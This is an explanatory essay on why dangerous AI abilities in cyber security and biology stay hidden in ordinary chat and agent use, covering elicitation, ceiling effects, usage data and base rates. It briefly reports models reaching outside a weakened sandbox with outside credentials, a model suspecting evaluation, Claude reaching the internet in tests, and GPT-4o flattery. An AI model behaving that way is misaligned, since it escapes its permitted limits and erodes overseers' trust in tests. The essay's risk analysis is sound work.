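# Why hazardous AI capabilities escape notice in ordinary use

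## What is a hazardous capability, and what must happen before a user notices one?

Most people who use artificial intelligence find it modestly useful, like a better search engine. Many of the people who build it or use it obsessively worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe both attitudes in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, a September article for the news site Axios, and hold that both reflect something real. The typical manager they describe has little time to experiment, uses the models to search and to improve emails and presentations, and doesn't understand the hype. Their typical employee of Anthropic, a leading AI company, watches the models improve all day and is sometimes spooked by what they do.

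Part of the gap exists because AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so insiders and outsiders are often talking about different software. But the gap remains after release. A manager can use a model happily for months while a security engineer considers the same model dangerous, and both can be accurately reporting what they have seen.

A hazardous capability is an ability of an AI model that could contribute to severe harm if someone used it or released the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the main candidates as cyber attack, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research, and unconstrained autonomy.

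In cyber security, the clearest example of a hazardous capability is finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic tested its model Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 publicly known security flaws, and the model rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Anthropic gave an example from biology in June 2026, when it announced the earlier Mythos 5. It asked its models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that carries gene therapies into the body. Its strongest models beat specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this. Anthropic warned that the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Abilities with both legitimate and harmful uses are called "dual-use".

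Autonomous action means a model doing things its operators did not intend. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and gave them tasks that mostly could not be solved inside it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios.

### Models, products and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it can only produce text. For example, it can write a command that would delete a file, but it can't run the command.

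A chat product combines a model with a text window, standing instructions, an account system and usually some filters. In an agent, the surrounding software, called a scaffold, also carries out the actions in the model's output, such as running a program, opening a web page or editing a file. It then feeds the results back so that the model can choose its next action. A scaffold can also give the model a memory and let it retry after a failure. The same model may answer a question in a chat window and work through a long project inside a scaffold.

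As models improve, they can need less scaffolding for the same task. Anthropic's earlier models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even when extra software gave them helpful tools, but the model the company released in June 2026 finished the game using only screenshots.

### Ability, tendency, permission and added means

People discussing dangerous AI often confuse what a model can do, what it tends to do, what a product allows, and how much the model adds to what a person could already do without it.

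A capability is what a model can do, but the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that how competently a system performs a task always depends on specific conditions. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual techniques. Testers write prompts that break a task into parts, give the model a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, build a scaffold of software around the model, or have several copies of it criticise one another. The Institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Someone who types a single plain question therefore sees much less than the model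 can do.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* points out that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on what the model could do. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of the opposite error, that test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because tests leave out many of the complications of real work. A model can therefore be less useful at work than its scores suggest and still have abilities that no tester has drawn out.

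A propensity is how readily a model does something in given conditions, as distinct from whether it can. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, puts it compactly: capabilities are the tasks a model can complete, propensities the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. The sandbox test is mostly about propensity. Mythos 5 reached outside in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and yet Anthropic considers Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cyber security work. It would be strange to read the falling numbers as a loss of skill. (They may also flatter the newest model somewhat, since it voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than earlier ones.)

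Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the distinction into mathematics. For a capability, they use a standard formula from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises once ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance is one half, and more ability always raises it. For a propensity such as caution, the chance of success is the product of two such curves, one rising and one falling. Success is therefore likely only within a band, because too much or too little caution can ruin a task.

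In one of their illustrations, a system biased towards red objects chooses between two pots of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight bias is enough to make it wrongly choose the red pot. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger bias would lead to the same mistake. Someone who saw only the first choice might conclude that the system cannot compare two numbers.

A model's general quality also reveals little about its propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' safety scores with their ratings on LMArena, a widely used ranking of general language ability, and found almost no correlation (about 0.10).

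A product may not allow everything its model can do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cyber security and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass verification. "Safeguards" covers training that makes a model decline certain requests, classifiers (separate models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block the dangerous ones), account checks, and monitoring.

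When classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5, the June 2026 version, an older and weaker model answered instead. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered this fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. So the typical Fable user used a model with the hazardous abilities throughout without encountering them.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other resources available to them. Researchers who study human performance use the word for any measurable gain from AI, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes, whereas safety researchers mostly ask whether the gain creates risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring harmful uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people working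 with the AI and H is the performance of comparable people who have only search engines, documents and other ordinary tools. A value of 1 means that the model adds nothing, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people could not do the task at all without the model, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a separate warning sign.

A ratio doesn't show the starting level, so a fivefold gain on a tiny chance of success may still leave a tiny chance. But the measure separates uplift from capability. A model that writes out a correct laboratory procedure has shown a capability, but it gives no uplift to a specialist who already knows the procedure, and perhaps little to a beginner who can't carry it out. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that much red-teaming (testers deliberately trying to elicit harmful behaviour) stops as soon as harmful text appears,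 before anyone asks what a person could do with it.

### From an ability to a report of it

Researchers saw early that a model's abilities might stay hidden after release. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) observed that developers could forecast the general performance of larger models quite well, but not their specific skills. A language model accepts any input on any subject, so an area of competence may remain unknown until someone supplies an input that reveals it.

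"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives two examples that look modest now. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on GPT-3, found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. The researchers also tested their own models on a task nobody had intended the models for, predicting which criminal defendants would reoffend. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for a commercial tool that US courts used. This ability came with scale, and the researchers found it only by testing for it.

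A natural reply is that millions of users will soon ask every question there is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a remark along those lines, which CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* quotes: a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. For some traits that works. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests missed how excessively its model GPT-4o flattered people, and the trait came to light after release. Flattery can turn up in any conversation, though. An ability to attack software can't, and between such an ability and public knowledge of it lie six steps:

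1. A user attempts the task.
2. The product supplies the means to do it.
3. The safeguards let the attempt through.
4. The attempt succeeds.
5. The user recognises the success.
6. Word of it reaches other people.

An ability can be fully present and still fail to appear at any one of these. Each step also depends on the ones before it, so the chance that the public hears of an ability is a product of six chances, and it can be very small for an ability that certainly exists. (A model without the ability would produce the same silence, which is why the question whether the danger is real needs tests built for that purpose.)

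A model might be able to find a serious flaw in a widely used web browser that would let an attacker take over the computer of anyone who opens a malicious page, but almost nobody will ask it to look for one. People want a letter shortened or a spreadsheet fixed, and even professional programmers mostly want help with their own code.

Suppose a curious user does ask the model, in an ordinary chat window, to find flaws in the browser. The model needs the browser's source code, which is too long to paste in, and somewhere to run the browser repeatedly on malformed pages and watch for crashes. Without these, it can offer only general remarks about where browsers tend to have flaws, and the user reasonably concludes that it knows only what is in a textbook.

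Another user has an agent with the code and tools in place, but the request is now worded just as a criminal would word it. A classifier blocks it or passes it to a weaker model, which searches and finds nothing. Unless the product tells the user about the switch, the stronger model appears to have failed when it was never used.

Even if the request gets through, a model that can find the flaw will not find it on every attempt. It may start in the wrong part of the program or stop searching too soon, and a casual user will probably stop after one failed attempt.

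Even if the search works and the model describes an error in how the browser handles memory, the user has to tell whether this is a real discovery or something the model confidently made up, since language models produce both. That requires reproducing the crash, judging whether an attacker could use it, and checking that nobody has already reported it. A user without that training may well dismiss the result.

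Even a user who understands what has happened may not make it public. A responsible user tells the browser's makers privately, so that they can repair the flaw before attackers learn of it, and the notice they eventually publish may not mention AI. An employee may be bound by confidentiality, and a thief has every reason to say nothing.

Mozilla's engineers got through all six when they searched Firefox for flaws with Anthropic's help. They used Mythos, the restricted version of the model, and ran whole scanning campaigns, whereas a casual user would have asked one question. One of the engineers, Brian Grinstead, said in remarks quoted by Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what its predecessor had achieved at finding vulnerabilities. Someone who asks Fable 5.2 for a recipe is using the same underlying model.

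## How often do users attempt hazardous tasks?

A hazardous ability can only come to light if somebody tries to use it, and most people use chatbots for other things. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) describe these uses in detail in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 on ChatGPT's free and paid consumer plans, and took one message from each. To protect users, nobody on the team read the messages. A program removed personal details, and a language model then read each message with up to ten earlier ones and assigned it to one of 24 categories. The team checked this method on a public collection of chats by comparing the model's categories with those chosen by human readers.

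Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice, health tips and brainstorming, made up about 29% of messages. Writing and looking up information each made up about 24% by mid-2025, and the three categories together accounted for nearly 80%. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or criticise something the user had supplied. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages over the year. It is the category closest to looking for software flaws, but only a loose match, because it also covers every request to explain an error message or fix a web page.

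None of the study's 24 categories is for hazardous requests, so it gives no rate for them. A question about how a virus enters a cell would go under tutoring or information, regardless of who asked it or why. One co-author, in the newsletter forklightning, calls sorting queries an art rather than a science, partly because the researcher rarely sees the full context behind a query.

Chatterji and colleagues also excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, and everyone on a business plan. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but someone who asked ChatGPT for help with a weapon would be unusually likely to delete the conversation or have their account banned. The study is still strong evidence that hazardous requests aren't common, but it can't show how rare they are.

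Even a tiny share of ChatGPT messages can be a large number. In June 2025 users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day. If one in a million were a serious request for help with an attack, ChatGPT would receive about 2,600 such requests a day, but the researchers' sample would contain only about one.

Online posts about AI use are an even worse guide. An earlier ranking, compiled by hand from Reddit posts and articles, put therapy and companionship first. Chatterji and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in actual ChatGPT traffic.

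### The growth of coding agents

Chat logs from 2025 don't reflect the biggest change since then. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of Claude's use, Anthropic (2026) reported that most people used its Claude models through conversation a year ago, but that sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks carried out by an agent. Much of the growth comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and Cowork, a similar product for office work. In a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic (2026) found that the average user spent 20 hours a week with the tool. The share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code, that showed signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

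OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, a fifth of them knowledge workers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). That is a lot of people with an agent that can run code, but less than 1% of the 700 million who were already using ChatGPT weekly in July 2025.

OpenAI leaves Codex out of its published ChatGPT figures. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI (2026) noted that Codex was probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Technical help had already fallen from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later in Chatterji and colleagues' data. OpenAI's data now run to September 2026, and the company still warns that they probably under-represent business and technical uses (OpenAI, 2026). So as programming moves to agents, the work people do in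 chat becomes less risky, even as they give AI more technical work overall.

Claude's users have always leaned further towards programming. In February 2026 coding was their most common use, at 35%, The Decoder (2026) reported, and it was already shifting out of the chat product. The June Economic Index counted what each chat or Cowork conversation produced, and on that measure code and technical work came to only about a sixth. Explanations led with 17%, followed by documents and reports with 15% and guidance with 11%. (The two counts use different methods, so nobody should read the difference as a fall by half in four months.)

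Chat users and agent users also get different impressions of the same company's technology, because the typical chat user works with a weaker model and sees one reply at a time. The typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human instruction, while the typical chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. Anthropic's stronger Opus models handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

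Having more agents does not necessarily lead to more hazardous attempts. At weekends, Claude Code use falls most for designing server software, debugging and data storage, and grows most for designing AI agents, automated trading and games. But many more people now have the tools to try something dangerous if they ever want to.

People also use chat for serious work. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 conversations each from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in over half of the Claude conversations it studied, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. They were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. A mistake in a will can be serious for a family, but the ability to draft wills is not a hazardous capability.

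### Eleven months without the biological filters

All of these figures come from products with filters, which might discourage people from asking. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an accident that came close to being an experiment on whether they do.

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

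A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody was reviewing the dangerous requests. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. It thinks such a person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026.

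After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 go through every message people had sent in the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

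About 95% of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's staff or from people on assignment. Even if each of the remaining 62 belonged to a different contractor, only about one contractor in 800 had an unassigned conversation that the model flagged, and none of those conversations clearly alarmed the people who read them. Dividing the 62 transcripts by the 133 million exchanges would not give a meaningful rate, because a single transcript can contain many exchanges.

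This is decent evidence that people with an open text box seldom ask for help with biological weapons, but it is unclear how far it extends to the public. The contractors worked for vendors that had at least some record of who they were, and they presumably expected somebody to read what they typed. They probably didn't know that the filters were off. A person with something to hide would behave differently there than at home. Finding nobody among 50,000 people is also consistent with a rate of several in 100,000, which would be tens of thousands of ChatGPT's weekly users.

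Most of the conversations were also short. Anthropic cites this as one reason it thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, which seems reasonable. But it also means that few contractors used a model in a way that would reveal what it could contribute to a long biological project. The episode provides no evidence about hacking, since both the missing classifiers and the later review dealt with biology.

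Staff read transcripts that the reviewing model had flagged, which can expose false alarms but not misses. Someone who broke a project into innocent-looking questions might leave no single message worth flagging. Automated searches at Anthropic have missed things before. In July 2026, after an AI agent had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet during security tests. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the search had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth incident. The company found that set only while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

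A few contractors did break the rules on the same platforms, in a different way. An outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that they had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models at the time, which they could access without the biological filters for about two weeks. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's disclosures, considers it unlikely that they were after biological weapons and would worry far more that they were copying the model's abilities into a rival one. Still, some people in a group of 50,000 sought unauthorized access.

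### What counts of flagged requests measure

The published figures for the general public mostly don't measure dangerous attempts. Filters triggered a switch to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of early Fable 5 sessions. But thezvi describes the biology classifiers on that generation of models as draconian and applied to "everything biological", so a student revising for a biology exam could plausibly set one off.

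Account bans are an even broader measure because they cover every kind of violation, from planning a poisoning to using Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). It also reversed 42,000 bans on appeal.

In the three outside studies of Claude conversations, some categories consisted of people seeking help with prohibited activities. Anthropic shared most of these categories with the researchers, but altered or withheld the ones that described how users got around its safeguards. Those altered or withheld categories covered between 3% and 4.3% of conversations, depending on the study. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) contains several reasons not to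 treat that range as a rate of misuse.

In these studies, Claude reads each conversation and answers a set of questions about it. Software then groups similar answers into categories, which Claude names. Claude is instructed to prefer labels that clearly describe harm, and it tends to find a problem when asked to look for one. For example, it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Category names also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in the group, so thousands of mild conversations may be filed under an alarming name. Anthropic strongly advises against using these categories to measure how common a harm is.

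The method can also undercount hazardous requests. To protect privacy, it drops any category with too few conversations or accounts, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. That rule is sensible for studying common tasks such as drafting emails, but it removes the kinds of requests that only a handful of people make.

Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because the base rate, the share of all messages that are serious attempts at something dangerous, is so low. Suppose one message in a million is such an attempt, and a classifier catches every one but wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand. On a day with 2.6 billion messages, it would flag about 2,600 real attempts and 2.6 million harmless messages, so only about one flag in a thousand would be genuine. If real attempts doubled overnight, total flags would rise by about 0.1%, and nobody would notice.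 A model rated all 62 contractor transcripts high risk, but human readers found nothing clearly concerning in any of them, which fits this pattern.

### How a few people can do serious harm

Even a very low rate of attempts is not reassuring in cyber security, where a single attempt can already do more than a little damage. The cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) come from operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic stresses that they are not typical misuse.

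Some users who attempted hazardous tasks were criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login credentials for more than 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Attackers from the same network reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. A separate espionage operation, which Anthropic connects to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

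These operators are very few compared with the millions of accounts that Anthropic bans in half a year. They did all this with Claude models below the Fable and Mythos class. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on those stronger models, and it attributes this at least partly to their safeguards.

The biological cases in the same investigation are fewer and less clear. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* mentions "gain-of-function" research on bird flu (work that gives a virus new or stronger properties) and a researcher who built a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them. WDBO (2026) reports another case, in which someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. People with scientific training can get far more out of a capable model than the general public can, and their requests are the hardest to distinguish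 from legitimate research.

A single attempt may be enough to cause the worst outcomes. Anthropic has tried to estimate the chance that a well-resourced group designs a new biological weapon, as thezvi reports. It gives a 1–10% chance that a particular group makes the attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt yields something much worse than COVID-19, and a 5–20% chance per decade that the weapon, once it exists, gets out deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. With ten such groups, the upper figure becomes 1 in 50 per decade, which Anthropic treats as a high estimate.

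These are guesses, and thezvi thinks several are too low, especially the chance that a large state would try if it believed it could succeed. But Anthropic calculates that even a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an event might involve a few hundred conversations, while people send ChatGPT about a trillion messages a year.

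As thezvi points out, very few people want to build such weapons, the barriers are high, and people mostly don't get round to doing things. The first serious attempt will therefore probably come well after AI models become good enough to help, so a lack of attempts doesn't show that models can't help.

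## Why do everyday tasks look the same whether or not a model is dangerous?

The rarity of hazardous requests matters more because ordinary requests give little hint of what a model can do. A model that can write attack software usually doesn't write noticeably better emails than the previous model, because the previous model already wrote them about as well as anyone needed.

Once two models both do a task almost perfectly, the task no longer shows which one is stronger, or by how much. Testers call this a ceiling effect. For example, an arithmetic test for ten-year-olds can't show whether an accountant or a professor of mathematics is better at mathematics.

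### How the ceiling hides a large gap

The capability formula given earlier shows how large the hidden gap can be. With its slope set to 1, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))), so it depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Suppose one model has an ability of 4 and another has 6. An everyday task has a difficulty of 0, and a hard one, such as writing a working exploit, has a difficulty of 6. In the table, p is the chance of success.

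| | Ability 4 | Ability 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the everyday task | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Success on the hard task | 12% | 50% |
| p(1−p) on the everyday task | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| p(1−p) on the hard task | 0.105 | 0.25 |

A user who gave the weaker model 50 everyday tasks would expect about one failure and have a 40% chance of seeing none. The stronger model would probably show no failures either, but it succeeds four times as often as the weaker one on the hard task.

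If p is the probability of success, p(1−p) measures how much a single trial reveals about ability. It is largest when success and failure are equally likely and shrinks towards zero when the result is nearly certain, because a predictable result provides little information. One attempt at the hard task reveals about 100 times as much as one attempt at the everyday task for the stronger model, and about six times as much for the weaker model.

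If someone has one of these two models and considers each equally likely, a single success on the hard task makes the stronger model about four times as likely as the weaker one. It would take roughly 90 successes in a row on everyday tasks to justify the same confidence.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of this formula to real models. From 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests), they estimated each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for about 81% of the variation on average. They estimate that two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, are about five months of typical progress apart, but expect both to score very highly on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading. Tests can also be too hard to separate models. GPT-2 was substantially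 better than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

The slope of the curve determines how quickly a benchmark stops being useful. The research group Epoch AI points out that when the curve is steep, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, so the benchmark soon reaches its ceiling.

### How close ordinary tasks are to the ceiling

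The average email has no difficulty score, but there is some recent evidence from questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google gave 18 models 544 such questions, for example how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They built every group of questions around one that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. The best five of the 18 models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Because the team left out questions that gave none of the five recent models any trouble, models probably do even better on many ordinary requests.

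The same easy questions separated models much better when Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on repeated runs and on close variants of each question. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, although each could solve nearly all the question groups when one success in several tries was enough.

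Everyday tasks do reveal something about a model's strength, but only over many repetitions. A company that ran the everyday task from the table a million times would see about 18,000 failures from the weaker model and 2,500 from the stronger. In a review of ways to measure AI agents, METR describes a scale for the "number of nines" of reliability, −log10(1−p), where p is the success rate. The two models score 1.7 and 2.6 on that scale. The company would care a great deal about this difference, but someone who asks for one letter at a time would never notice it.

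Letters also vary in style, and people notice when a new model writes more pleasantly. But style is an even less direct guide to a model's hacking ability than accuracy is.

### Experts misjudged models for the same reason

Even professional testers of hacking ability have found their tests too easy to tell the strongest models apart. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of security benchmarks.

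Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces this disagreement to two causes. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many benchmarks were also nearly saturated, with the best models already scoring close to the maximum, so the tests couldn't show much of a lead. Newer and harder tests did show a lead. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index, the released version of Mythos Preview came out about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. The 90% intervals are wide (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months), so the size of the lead is uncertain.

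An office worker who compares two models on spreadsheets gets far less evidence of their hacking ability than specialized tests provide, and models are outgrowing even those tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the older ones as isolated exercises, such as solving a staged hacking puzzle or rediscovering a flaw that had already been fixed. It also cites a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that models now reach near-top scores within months on evaluations meant to challenge them for years. METR notes that the UK's AI Security Institute capped the number of tokens (pieces of words) a model could use in one set of tests, because without the cap the models succeeded too often for the Institute to calculate how long a task they could handle.

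### Is debugging the same skill as hacking?

Programmers seem better placed than office workers to notice a hazardous ability in a model. Working out why a program crashes is close to finding a flaw that an attacker could use, so many programmers may be using a hazardous skill harmlessly every day when they ask a model to debug their code. If that skill improved sharply, they should notice.

The strength of this objection depends on Epoch AI's distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it. A model might find a flaw by reading through a program for a line that could corrupt the computer's memory. To exploit the flaw, the model has to work out an input that corrupts the memory in a precise way, so that the program crashes or, much worse, runs whatever code the attacker chooses.

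The objection is largely right about finding flaws. Epoch AI judged that models before Mythos Preview were already very good at it. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. The results that the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, received from Mythos Preview contained one minor flaw and four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched that code, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model found more advanced problems than those tools had.

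Companies with early access found many more serious flaws than before. Across 21 notable organisations, the count in May 2026 was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic's programme for these companies came with up to $100 million in credits, so some of the rise may reflect more searching rather than better searching. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage at finding flaws lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. A programmer using it for ordinary debugging might find it somewhat more dependable, which would give little cause for alarm.

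Mythos Preview improved more clearly at exploitation. It often wrote exploits that let an attacker run any code, which earlier Claude models had rarely managed. Debugging rarely reveals this ability, because a programmer who finds a memory error wants to fix it and has no reason to ask for an input that uses it to take control of the machine.

Most of the bugs people bring to a coding agent are probably easy for a current model, so the agent fixes them whether or not it could also write an exploit. Someone who works on the internals of a browser or an operating system would learn more about a model's abilities from daily use, because some of that work is hard enough for a strong model to fail at.

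### How well general ability predicts hazardous ability

Users who know that a new model is much better in general might also infer that it's better at hazardous tasks, without trying any.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order. For benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that whichever of two models scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other about three times in four.

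Part of that agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 at almost anything, so benchmarks that cover many years will correlate well with each other. The agreement could be much weaker among models released within a few months of each other. Epoch AI's categories also don't include biology or cyber security.

*Safetywashing* (2024) examined the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security, and found that models with greater general ability knew considerably more of the hazardous material. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that more capable models tended to make fewer mistakes on tests about laboratory procedures. The second result is weaker evidence of a link with general ability, because half of the study's "capability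 score" came from other biology tests.

The trend has continued with newer models. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, reports that leading models have passed its human-expert baselines and are still improving. In a talk titled *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai showed scores rising on every biology test on the organisation's dashboard. Specialising in programming doesn't seem to make a model much better at biology. Meta's coding model did no better on chemical and biological tests than other open models of similar ability, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*.

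It is less clear why abilities rise together, and the reason affects how far anyone can rely on the pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving a model at anything improves it at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on them all at once because customers want them all.

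In the analysis, a single general factor explained about half of the variation in scores. In a second, much smaller pattern, models were good at operating software and doing office tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models showed this pattern most strongly. This is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. But Anthropic's later models did well on the virus-shell task without explicit training for it, as one would expect in the deep world.

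Developers can also deliberately weaken the link between general ability and hazardous skill. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a training method that lowered a model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark while largely preserving its general ability. Training can selectively raise a hazardous skill too. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) presents a small, security-trained model that competes with significantly larger ones on cyber security benchmarks, which its general scores would not have revealed.

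The usual measures of general AI ability include few tests of hacking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that Epoch's general index contains almost no cyber security benchmarks, and that Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate cyber security index.

General ability is a fair guide to hazardous capabilities from one generation of models to the next, but a much less dependable one between rivals released around the same time. We can reasonably expect next year's best model to be better at hacking than this year's. A typical chat user has trouble seeing differences in general ability, though, because weaker and stronger models both do well on everyday tasks.

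### What an obvious blunder reveals

Users notice mistakes, which can make a model seem less dangerous than it is. Under the formula, failing an easy task is strong evidence that a model is weak. A single failure on the everyday task in the table makes it about seven times as likely that the user has the weaker model as the stronger one.

That inference assumes that the model finds the same things easy as people do. Often it doesn't, and researchers call this mix of strengths and weaknesses a "jagged frontier". In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, against 67% for people, and did no worse on the problems people found hard than on the others. Participants asked to predict its results still expected it to struggle where people struggle. They also lost more confidence in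 it when it failed a problem that people find easy than when it failed a hard one.

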